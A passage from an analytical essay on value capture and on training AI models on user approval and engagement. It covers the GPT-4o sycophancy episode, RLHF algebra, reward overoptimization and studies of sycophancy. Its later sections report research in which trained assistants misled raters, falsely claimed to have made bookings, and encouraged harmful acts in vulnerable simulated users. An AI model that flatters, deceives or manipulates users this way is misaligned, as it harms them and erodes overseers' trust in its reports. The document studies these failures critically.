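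Nguyen takes one example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry that comes closer to removing the incentive. The United Nations publishes a Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it issued the ranking with a long report and clear warnings that a single number grossly oversimplified quality of life. Most readers ignored the report, and governments around the world tried to improve their rankings, although no money or other concrete reward depended on them. Governments still had something to gain, because they like to look good to voters and to each other, but they faced nothing like the loss of donations that law schools did.

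### When the measure takes over

The American sociologist Robert Merton described part of this as "displacement of goals" in his essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), long before law school rankings existed. An organization adopts rules to serve some purpose, and trains and rewards its officials for following them reliably. In time, the officials treat following the rules as the purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with an American expedition. Officials held that Balchen could not become a US citizen because citizenship required five years of continuous residence and he had spent part of that time in Antarctica. The rule presumably existed to ensure that new citizens had a real tie to the country, but the officials applied it against someone who was away serving on an American expedition.

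Goal displacement can happen with measures as well as rules, as when a law school pursues its rank in place of its mission. Merton was concerned with organizations and the people who work in them. Nguyen's idea of value capture also covers private individuals who have no boss and no rulebook, such as a person with a step counter. It has three conditions:

1. An agent, who may be a person or a group, has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully worked out, or is still developing such values.
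2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit expression of some value, usually one that is simplified, standardized or turned into a number.
3. That expression comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the area concerned, and the agent adopts it without modifying it.

Nguyen opens with a couple who went on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They refused to go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners because they hadn't yet reached their daily step targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They got a clear number from the step counter every day but had no such measure of friendship.

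The third condition is stricter than it looks, because capture requires that you keep using the value exactly as you found it. People get most of their values from parents, friends, teachers and religions, and Nguyen has no objection to that. If a friend teaches you to love jazz and you gradually work out what you love about it, you have made the value your own, so you haven't been captured.

Capture can take two forms. In wholesale capture, the person's idea of what they value changes, and they will say so if asked. Someone who entered a profession for the joy of it now says that the point is the money. In application capture, the person keeps the stated value but uses the metric to judge particular cases. An academic still sincerely says that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges an article's success by how often it is cited and models her next one on the articles that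 did well. A questionnaire about her values would not detect this change. Both forms count as a change of ends in the sense defined in the first section.

Nguyen describes his own value capture in similar terms in an interview that Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* excerpted in 2026. He says he went to graduate school because he loved strange questions about beauty and the meaning of life. There he learned that philosophers rank their journals and departments, and he became obsessed with moving up. He ended up writing technical papers that bored him, though he could only have chosen the profession out of love.

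A person can rely on a score without being captured by it. Suppose a man wants to feel well in his body. That goal is too vague to act on every morning, so he aims for a number of steps. After a few months he asks whether he feels better. If he does, he carries on, and if his knees hurt, he takes up swimming. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy, and it is harmless because the man still uses his own idea of health to decide whether to keep the step count. Similarly, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may want the influence that a well-ranked school brings. She can weigh rank against what each school would teach her about activism, and might turn down the highest-ranked school that admits her.

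These people can be hard to tell from captured ones, because on most days they do the same things. The difference shows only when raising the measure no longer serves the purpose, and then only if the person notices. Nguyen adds that capture often begins as controlled use. He has heard many people say that they bought a step counter to be healthier or happier and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

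### Is it bad to take one's values from a score?

Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, which saves effort but gives a worse fit. To explain the worse fit, he draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people discover what to value by trying things out. They live with a goal for a while, notice whether they are absorbed or miserable, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do, and dreaded his days out. Then he looked for elegant climbs he could do with control, and began to enjoy himself. If he had stuck to the scale, his own experience could not have improved his goal.

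Nguyen thinks a better metric would not remove the problem, because large institutions need rigid metrics. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support a family, so it was smaller where the soil was fertile. This made it a better unit than the acre for a king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally, but only people who knew the local soil and weather could judge how big a hide was. A distant official could not check their judgment the way anyone can check a measurement in acres. Grades, citation counts and rankings are useful to administrators because they mean the same thing everywhere, but that also makes them unlikely to fit any particular person.

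Critics can reply that people often choose value capture. Someone who wants to exercise but never does may buy a step counter because its reminders will push her to, and she may be freer for it, since she now does what she had wanted to do. Nguyen takes this seriously, and cites the game designer Jane McGonigal, who defends turning dull tasks into games because it makes them fun. He also mentions Owens and Cribb, who argue that fitness trackers can generally help people in their own deliberations, even though the devices do nothing about the social inequalities that stop some people from acting on their decisions. Nguyen thinks the trackers harm the deliberation too. He once argued that value capture is bad because it violates a person's autonomy, but he gave up that argument after reading feminist philosophers on how much even the most independent people owe to others. His present argument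 doesn't depend on consent, because a goal that someone accepted freely can still fit her badly.

The argument depends on people being good judges of what suits them, and the physics experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are. The students had the kind of feedback that Nguyen recommends. They felt frustrated in the active sessions and absorbed in the lectures, and if they had adjusted their habits accordingly, they would have learned less physics. A standardized test written by someone else was a better guide to their learning than their own experience. Nguyen could fairly answer that the test measured how much they had learned, not whether physics was worth learning, and that boredom may be good evidence of whether it was. But people have to make both judgments at once, and a student who is miserable in the third week can't easily tell whether she has chosen the wrong subject or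 reached the hard part of the right one.

We also don't know how common capture is. Nguyen says empirical work shows that it is quite common, but that work largely studies measures that became famous for their influence. Researchers are unlikely to write a book about a metric that people mostly ignored. And we have to compare a bad metric with whatever people would use without it. Before the ranking, an applicant from a family of lawyers could ask her relatives which schools were good, but an applicant who knew no lawyers may have gained more from a crude public list than she lost.

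Nguyen also accepts much of the case for metrics. People who want to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates need a shared target that strangers in different countries can understand, and such a target can't reflect everyone's personal sense of what matters. He proposes dividing values by scale, as a federal country divides its laws, so that people pursue some together under one definition and leave others, such as fitness or taste in music, to individuals and small groups. Metrics also let outsiders check on institutions. The Air Force Academy's professors presumably had opinions about which colleagues taught well, but showing how little the ratings reflected later learning required common exams and thousands of grades.

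### Why some scores did more harm than others

What raters could know made a large difference. Patients could tell whether a doctor had listened to them, but physics students could not tell at the end of a class how much they had learned, and calculus students could not tell how well prepared they were for aeronautical engineering, a course they had not yet taken. An assistant's users can likewise judge whether an answer was clear and polite, but often not what it will do for them later.

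The timing of the score mattered more than whether it was subjective. An end-of-course exam is objective, but it went wrong in the same way as the ratings because both came too early. Feedback also came too early in the shopping trial. However, a university that waited for grades in later courses would have to decide on some promotions before those grades were available, and the grades would also reflect the influence of other teachers.

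The stakes attached to scores probably matter as well, though the evidence is thin. None of the main studies of teaching or patient satisfaction varied whether the scores had consequences for anyone. The law schools are the clearest case of people changing what they did to score well, and they faced heavy losses if they refused. They were also judged by a single formula, which gave a school no credit for serving its neighborhood very well. If there had been several measures to choose from, such a school might have found one that suited its mission.

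Finally, somebody has to check from time to time whether the score still serves its purpose, and be free to drop the score if it doesn't. The man with the sore knees could take up swimming whenever he liked, but a dean who thought the ranking foolish could not opt out of it without losing applicants who believed in it. AI developers are freer than the dean because they choose their own training signals, but they compete for customers who may compare assistants by how pleasant they are to use. Developers are also more exposed to value capture than the users who rate their assistants, because those users have no score to raise, while the engineers who train the assistant may see its approval rate every day and seldom or never see how its users are doing a year later.

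## How far are assistants trained on approval, convenience and engagement?

Developers can train an assistant to increase a signal from users, such as its approval rate. They can also use the signal to choose which of several finished versions to release, and managers can use it to run the business, for example by setting growth targets. A company that tracks approval every day therefore isn't necessarily training its assistant on it. The public evidence is strongest for approval, which companies acknowledge using in training. At OpenAI, engagement has influenced releases and business targets, but it is less clear that any company trains an assistant on it directly. There is very little evidence about convenience.

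### What goes into training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals that the company combines in training: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec (the company's rules for model behavior), and whether users like them. Meta's training on "Love" reactions also used approval, though with continued use in mind.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that OpenAI had come to rely more on one-click feedback from users, and that this considerably raised daily use of its GPT-4o model and helped make the model sycophantic. According to the full story, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day,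 and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their preferences, a method staff called "local user preference optimization."

According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions that OpenAI trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers, it did far better than expected. The extra approval may have reflected a real improvement, since answers can become clearer or kinder without the model getting better at science or reasoning. Still, some staff warned that overusing approval signals could make the model unsafe.

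OpenAI's account doesn't give the weight of each signal, which is what we most need to know. Users' ratings could make up a hundredth of the total reward or half of it. The account's list of signals doesn't mention return visits or how much effort a user saved, but the list isn't meant to be complete.

Speed clearly matters to OpenAI, which advertised GPT-5 as outperforming an earlier reasoning model while generating 50–80% fewer tokens, the units of text a model produces. But speed isn't evidence that training rewarded saving users effort. Convenience may enter training mostly through approval, as when raters prefer a finished essay to an outline.

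### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The update also did well in tests before its release. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users a new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI says it looks at ratings, choices between responses and usage patterns in these tests, so both approval and engagement can affect which version it releases. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.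 Four of them said users preferred the responses of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

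Complaints began almost at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found the model validating people's doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A few days later, in what it called an early assessment, it added that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse. Retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal would show how much that signal contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't report such an experiment.

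The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model's responses, and training had already pushed the model toward responses they liked. Although the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI's release process had no separate test for it.

The complaints that ended the release were also user feedback. People may have noticed the flattery only after several days, or those who complained loudly may have had different tastes from the people in the test. Either way, a company that considered what users said about the model as well as what they clicked would have had reason to withdraw it.

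### What tests of retention can select for

A/B tests can shape an assistant even if nobody trains it on engagement. Suppose a company tests many updates over time and keeps only those that increase the share of users who come back. Each update changes many behaviors at once, some by accident. Over time, behaviors that bring users back will accumulate, as useful traits do under natural selection.

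Often this will be real improvement, because people return to an assistant that solves their problems. But making a model more capable is hard, and there are easier ways to keep people. An assistant can agree with users' mistakes, or end a complete answer with another question. It can guess instead of admitting it doesn't know, so that the user doesn't try a competitor, or recommend a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature free. It can also encourage users to treat it as a friend. The student who wants to write well might come back more often if it taught her less in each session. No one at the company has to intend any of this, because a change that keeps people using the assistant does well in the test, however it keeps them.

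The main reason to doubt that selecting updates by A/B test has had much effect so far is that it involves few decisions. A company that tests one update a week and either keeps or drops it makes 52 decisions a year. By comparison, GPT-4o's training drew on choices between responses that users made millions of times a day. This comparison may understate the effect of A/B tests, though, because engineers learn which kinds of updates tend to pass and can propose more of them.

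HH fits the argument, since it was more sycophantic and better at bringing people back. But it was one of a handful of finalists, and we don't know how sycophantic the others were. To confirm the argument, a company would have to compare many updates that passed its retention tests with many that failed. If the updates that passed made the assistant no more accurate or useful, but made it ask more needless questions and admit ignorance less often, the tests would be selecting for unhelpful behavior.

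An experiment would be better still. Researchers could start from one model and run two series of updates. In one series they would keep the updates that improved retention, and in the other they would keep those that helped people finish their tasks. If the two resulting assistants behaved alike, retention would be a reasonable proxy for helpfulness. Outsiders can compare the versions a company releases, but they never see the ones it rejected.

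### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In effect, it rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success but keeps return visits, which also measure engagement. The student who gets her essay in a minute and returns the next week would count as a success on both of OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but doesn't say how.

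Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5. Platformer reported that the company immediately cut off access to GPT-4o, which set off a large backlash. OpenAI had made the new model less effusive, and many users found it cold. One wrote that the upgrade had "killed off someone" they had come to appreciate as a friend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by restoring GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to the *Journal* story that Low reposted.

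Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media thought GPT-5 was safer than the older model, and found it better at detecting mental health problems. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. We can't tell from either figure how often ChatGPT made someone ill without a comparison with similar people who didn't use it.

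The protest shows that a company faces pressure when it makes its assistant less agreeable, even for good reasons. It doesn't prove that people in general prefer flattery. Users had complained about too much of it in April, and those who complained in August were self-selected. Some of the August group also wanted companionship, and for them a warm model served an end as well as being pleasant.

That pressure continued in October 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that in a December memo about competition from Google, Altman called for "better use of user signals." Using those signals need not mean repeating the April mistake. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training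 to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances it with expert review and safety testing.

OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* describes petitions, open letters and supporters who flooded the chat during a podcast appearance by Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's conversational style when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a "friendly" tone. Letting people choose is fairer to those with different ends than giving everyone the same personality, but we can't infer from it how much users' clicks now count in training.

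### Advertising and the reasons to want people back

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The Information reported that about 35 million, or 5%, of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users were paying when OpenAI launched an agent that does tasks for people. By October 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI had begun showing ads about eight months earlier and said they would help pay for the free and low-cost versions.

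OpenAI's ad revenue grew quickly. The company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported an annualized rate of $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. These rates project recent sales over a whole year, so holiday shopping may have inflated the latest one.

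OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and says that advertising doesn't influence those answers. The ads do depend on what users write. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that uses several messages to work out what a person wants and runs the auction among advertisers. If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertising would affect the assistant only indirectly, by making each additional visit worth more to the company.

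Advertising can reward more visits without rewarding longer ones. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or bid for results such as purchases, so a person choosing a tent may earn OpenAI more in two minutes than a lonely person does in three hours. This weakens the comparison with apps that profit from holding people's attention, but it gives the company a reason to favor conversations that end in a purchase. OpenAI also plans to let businesses reach users in "more native ways," which could make it harder to tell help from selling. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that work on the model's alignment.

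Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, when it promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep ads out of conversations with Claude, including ads that appear separately from the answers. It argued that even separate ads would give it an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The company makes its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It acknowledged that this involves tradeoffs, and promised to explain its reasons if it has to revisit the policy.

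Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude removes one reason to pursue engagement, but subscriptions are another, because a subscriber who stops using Claude will probably stop paying. Anthropic doesn't say in the pledge whether it uses return visits to choose between versions of Claude. It also benefits from the contrast with OpenAI, since the two compete for customers. Still, the pledge is easier to check than a promise about training, because any user can see whether there are ads.

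### What pulls the other way

Training a model on checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests, doesn't reward flattery. But a version can be both good at mathematics and sycophantic, and the company has to release the two traits together. When OpenAI rolled back HH, it returned to a version from March that Altman also seemed to consider too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

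Written rules can help if a company tests whether its models follow them. The Model Spec did not prevent the April release, but OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. That October, it said that changes to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer responses that didn't fully follow its mental health guide. Anthropic says that its constitution for Claude guides training, which should give the company a similar way to resist users' momentary preferences. We can't tell from either company's statements whether training favors the rule or users' approval when the two conflict.

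Customers who pay for finished work may be the strongest commercial counterweight to training assistants for approval and engagement. A business that buys code can run it, and will notice if the assistant praised a bad design. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI among corporate clients. CTech, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in 2026 that OpenAI's head of products called Anthropic's progress a wake-up call and urged OpenAI to regain its lead among developers and businesses.

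Such customers do less for people like the student, because an employer's ends can differ from those of the employees who use the assistant. A manager who pays for market reports has good reason to drop an assistant that gets the figures wrong, but less reason to care whether the junior analyst who used it is learning to write reports himself.

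## How can training on approval lead away from users' ends?

People tend to approve of answers that are clear, correct and useful, so training on approval will often serve their ends. But people also approve of answers for other reasons, and training strengthens whatever high-scoring answers have in common. Simple algebra shows when this helps users and when it hurts them.

### From raters' choices to the assistant's answers

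As the first section explains, the preference model gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing the sum, over all recorded pairs, of

log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]

The developer then trains the assistant to maximize

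average score − β × KL(new assistant, starting assistant)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two assistants give every answer equally often, and it grows as the new one favors answers that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets how heavily the developer penalizes such changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact solution for an idealized assistant (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the engineers' name for this kind of training). The new probability of each answer is proportional to

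starting probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose the starting assistant answers the student's request with a finished essay half the time and with an outline and questions the other half. The essay scores one point higher because 73% of raters prefer it. With β = 1, the trained assistant writes the essay 73% of the time, and with β = 0.5, 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes the essay more than 99.9% of the time, so users almost never get the outline, even though more than a quarter of raters preferred it.

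### Substance and flattery

Suppose that answers vary in substance, s, which is how much they help with the user's end, and in flattery, f, which is how much they please without helping. Among the starting assistant's answers, each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and neither predicts the other. Approval is s + af, where a is the weight raters give to flattery. Service to the user's ends is s − bf, where b is the damage flattery does.

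If the preference model learns approval perfectly, training shifts both bell curves without changing their shape. Average substance rises to 1/β and average flattery to a/β, so service changes by (1 − ab)/β. Training on service itself would raise it by (1 + b²)/β. The table shows the results for b = 1.

| Training target | Change in substance | Change in flattery | Change in service |
|---|---|---|---|
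| Approval, a = 0.5 | +1/β | +0.5/β | +0.5/β |
| Approval, a = 2 | +1/β | +2/β | −1/β |
| Service itself | +1/β | −1/β | +2/β |

Divergence therefore need not leave users worse off than before training. With a = 0.5, raters reward flattery and users still gain, though only a quarter as much as they would from training on service. The table slightly overstates the difference, because at the same β, training on service moves the assistant farther from its starting point. If both assistants moved equally far, the one trained on approval would deliver about a third of the possible gain.

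With a = 2, training leaves users worse off, but approval rises more than it did with a = 0.5. A company that tracked only approval would therefore think the harmful training had gone better.

In this model, training on approval does harm when ab is greater than 1, so the harm depends on both how much raters like flattery and how much it hurts users. The damage, b, differs between people and could even be negative for someone who wants encouragement through a hard month. Training on approval would then serve that person better than the table suggests.

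### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

In the worked example, a smaller β makes the gain or loss larger but never turns a gain into a loss. This pattern doesn't always hold for real preference models, because they learn from a limited number of choices. They are fairly accurate about answers like those that raters compared, but less accurate about unusual ones. As training pushes the assistant toward unusual answers with high scores, more of those scores are wrong. The score then keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls, which engineers call overoptimization.

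Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the best-known experiment, by Gao and colleagues (2023). A fixed model stood in for the human raters, so the researchers could check every answer against the "true" preferences. True quality first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then declined. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the problem persists in methods that train directly on recorded choices and in those that generate several answers and pick the best.

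Aouad and colleagues worked out how much more data helps. If K is the divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that a developer who lets K grow much beyond log M is mostly training on the preference model's mistakes.

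With more comparisons, a preference model's score would match raters' approval more closely, but any gap between approval and users' ends would remain. If raters like flattery, a model trained on unlimited data will score flattering answers higher by as much as raters prefer them.

### Raters who reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which kinds of answers raters reward. They used a language model to label 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater had chosen. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

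The researchers then tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher almost half the time. Further training against this preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others.

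Shapira and colleagues explain why the effects can be mixed. They prove that training makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with e^(score/β) among the starting assistant's answers. To see how often this happens with sycophancy, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophantic answers became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

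They also conjecture that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' choices. A user who holds a false belief may reward an answer for matching it, but an independent rater may not share the belief. They didn't test the conjecture, but it would help explain why the thumbs-up signal caused trouble for GPT-4o.

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that raters contribute less to sycophancy than researchers had assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. After the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons,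 by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase came from a further stage that used automatically checkable rewards, after which one model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 94% of the time, up from 82% after preference training.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement, with exceptions that depended on who was choosing. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while paid annotators from five countries, in a project designed to capture diverse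 values, slightly favored the less agreeable one.

These results are compatible with the theorem, since increases on some questions and decreases on others can cancel out in an average. But they suggest that a is usually small, at least for agreement. Yang and colleagues, however, studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and unlike GPT-4o, none of these models learned from live user ratings. Preferences can also enter at the earlier stage, if the people or models that supply the sample answers choose agreeable ones.

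The pressure remains when a language model replaces people as the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small assistant on the verdicts of such a model. They deliberately chose values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The assistant agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized those values than when the instructions played them down.

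### Raters who cannot check the answer

Flattery can lead training astray even if raters care little for it, provided they are bad at recognizing substance. Suppose approval is cs + af, where c is how well raters can detect substance. Training then changes service by (c − ab)/β. With a = 0.5, training improves service somewhat if c is 1, but makes it worse if c falls to 0.3 because the raters are in a hurry or lack expertise.

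In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying imitations of human judgment. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

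But the experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the preference models never saw the texts that the reading questions were about. The assistant saw only the opening of each text, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full texts and a newer model, accuracy now rose during training, from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges, so we don't know whether people would still have accepted more wrong answers.

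The reversal fits the formula. In the original setup, the assistant usually couldn't know the right answer and the preference model couldn't recognize it, so c was close to zero and training could improve almost nothing but persuasiveness. With the texts restored, being right was an easier way to score well. Competent raters who have the relevant material may therefore be unlikely to train an assistant to mislead them. But laypeople who ask about drug interactions or tax law, and raters who have to judge the answers, are closer to the original setup.

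### Judgments made before the consequences appear

More time and expertise can help a rater find a bug in a program, but a rater can at best guess how an answer will affect the student's exam essay. An experienced writing teacher might foresee that the outline would help the student more, but a rater asked which answer better fulfills the request has little reason to consider that.

Training on approval can change effects that nobody foresees if they correlate with what raters can see. Suppose service has an extra part, the later benefit of an answer, which also follows a standard normal distribution. If this benefit is unrelated to what raters reward, training neither helps nor harms it. But a finished essay looks more useful than an outline because it leaves the student less to do, which also gives the student less practice. If the correlation between visible substance and later benefit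 is −0.5, training on approval lowers the later benefit by 0.5/β. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, that cancels the gain in the table, even though raters like flattery no more than before.

The shopping trial by Liang and colleagues is the best evidence that timing matters, because the two assistants differed in when the feedback came. They also found benefits from delayed feedback in simulations of three kinds of consulting task, but they acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not capture a long causal chain. Simulating the student's outcome, unlike checking whether a product has the feature a shopper needs, would require a good theory of how people learn to write.

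Sharma and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* that most preference datasets record short-term judgments. They also found that even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably discourage responses that could lead users to act against their own values.

### Feedback that the assistant can influence

Training can raise ratings by finding answers that suit raters' existing tastes. An assistant that talks with the person who rates it can also raise its rating by changing what that person believes or does. If such answers earn better ratings, training makes them more common.

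*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with users simulated by language models. In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant reported the error. After training, the assistant claimed to have made the booking or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but still steered users away from booking.

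In another setting, users described problems such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from what they said about themselves, and encouraged them while giving the others sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change, because the chatbot behaved well with almost everyone.

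This kind of targeting is harder when the ratings come from paid raters. An assistant usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. When users rate answers themselves, the conversation may describe the rater in detail.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. They wrote instructions under which some users rewarded harmful answers, and showed that a model could learn through training to find and exploit those users. This shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many people give it. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. In it, users who took harmful advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation.

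Evidence from real users shows a milder effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers trained two versions of an assistant partly to attract "Love" reactions, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. In a live test, the version that put less weight on these reactions received 9.7% more of them than a version trained without this signal, and the version that put more weight on them received 28% more. The trained versions also scored worse on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight increased. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With more weight on reactions, the assistant began adding sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

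A sign-off like that asks for a reaction and gives the user nothing in return, but it isn't a lie about a booking. The researchers didn't report any targeting of vulnerable people, although an average over all users would be a poor way to detect it. Safety scores dropped at least partly because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a justified one, which taught the preference model to give refusals lower scores.

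### One score for people with different ends

Training on raters' choices can serve users badly on average even if every rater judges perfectly, knows the consequences and can't be flattered or misled. This can happen when people who send the same request have different ends, as the student and her classmate do.

Suppose 100 people ask for an essay. Fifteen want to become better writers, so coaching is worth 1 to each of them and a finished essay is worth 0. To each of the other 85, the essay is worth 0.1 and coaching is worth 0. People choose somewhat randomly, but more reliably when the difference in value is larger. Under the usual formula, with that difference multiplied by 5, the would-be writers choose coaching 99% of the time and the others choose the essay 62% of the time. The essay wins 53% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. But giving everyone coaching would produce an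 average value of 0.15, compared with 0.085 for giving everyone the essay.

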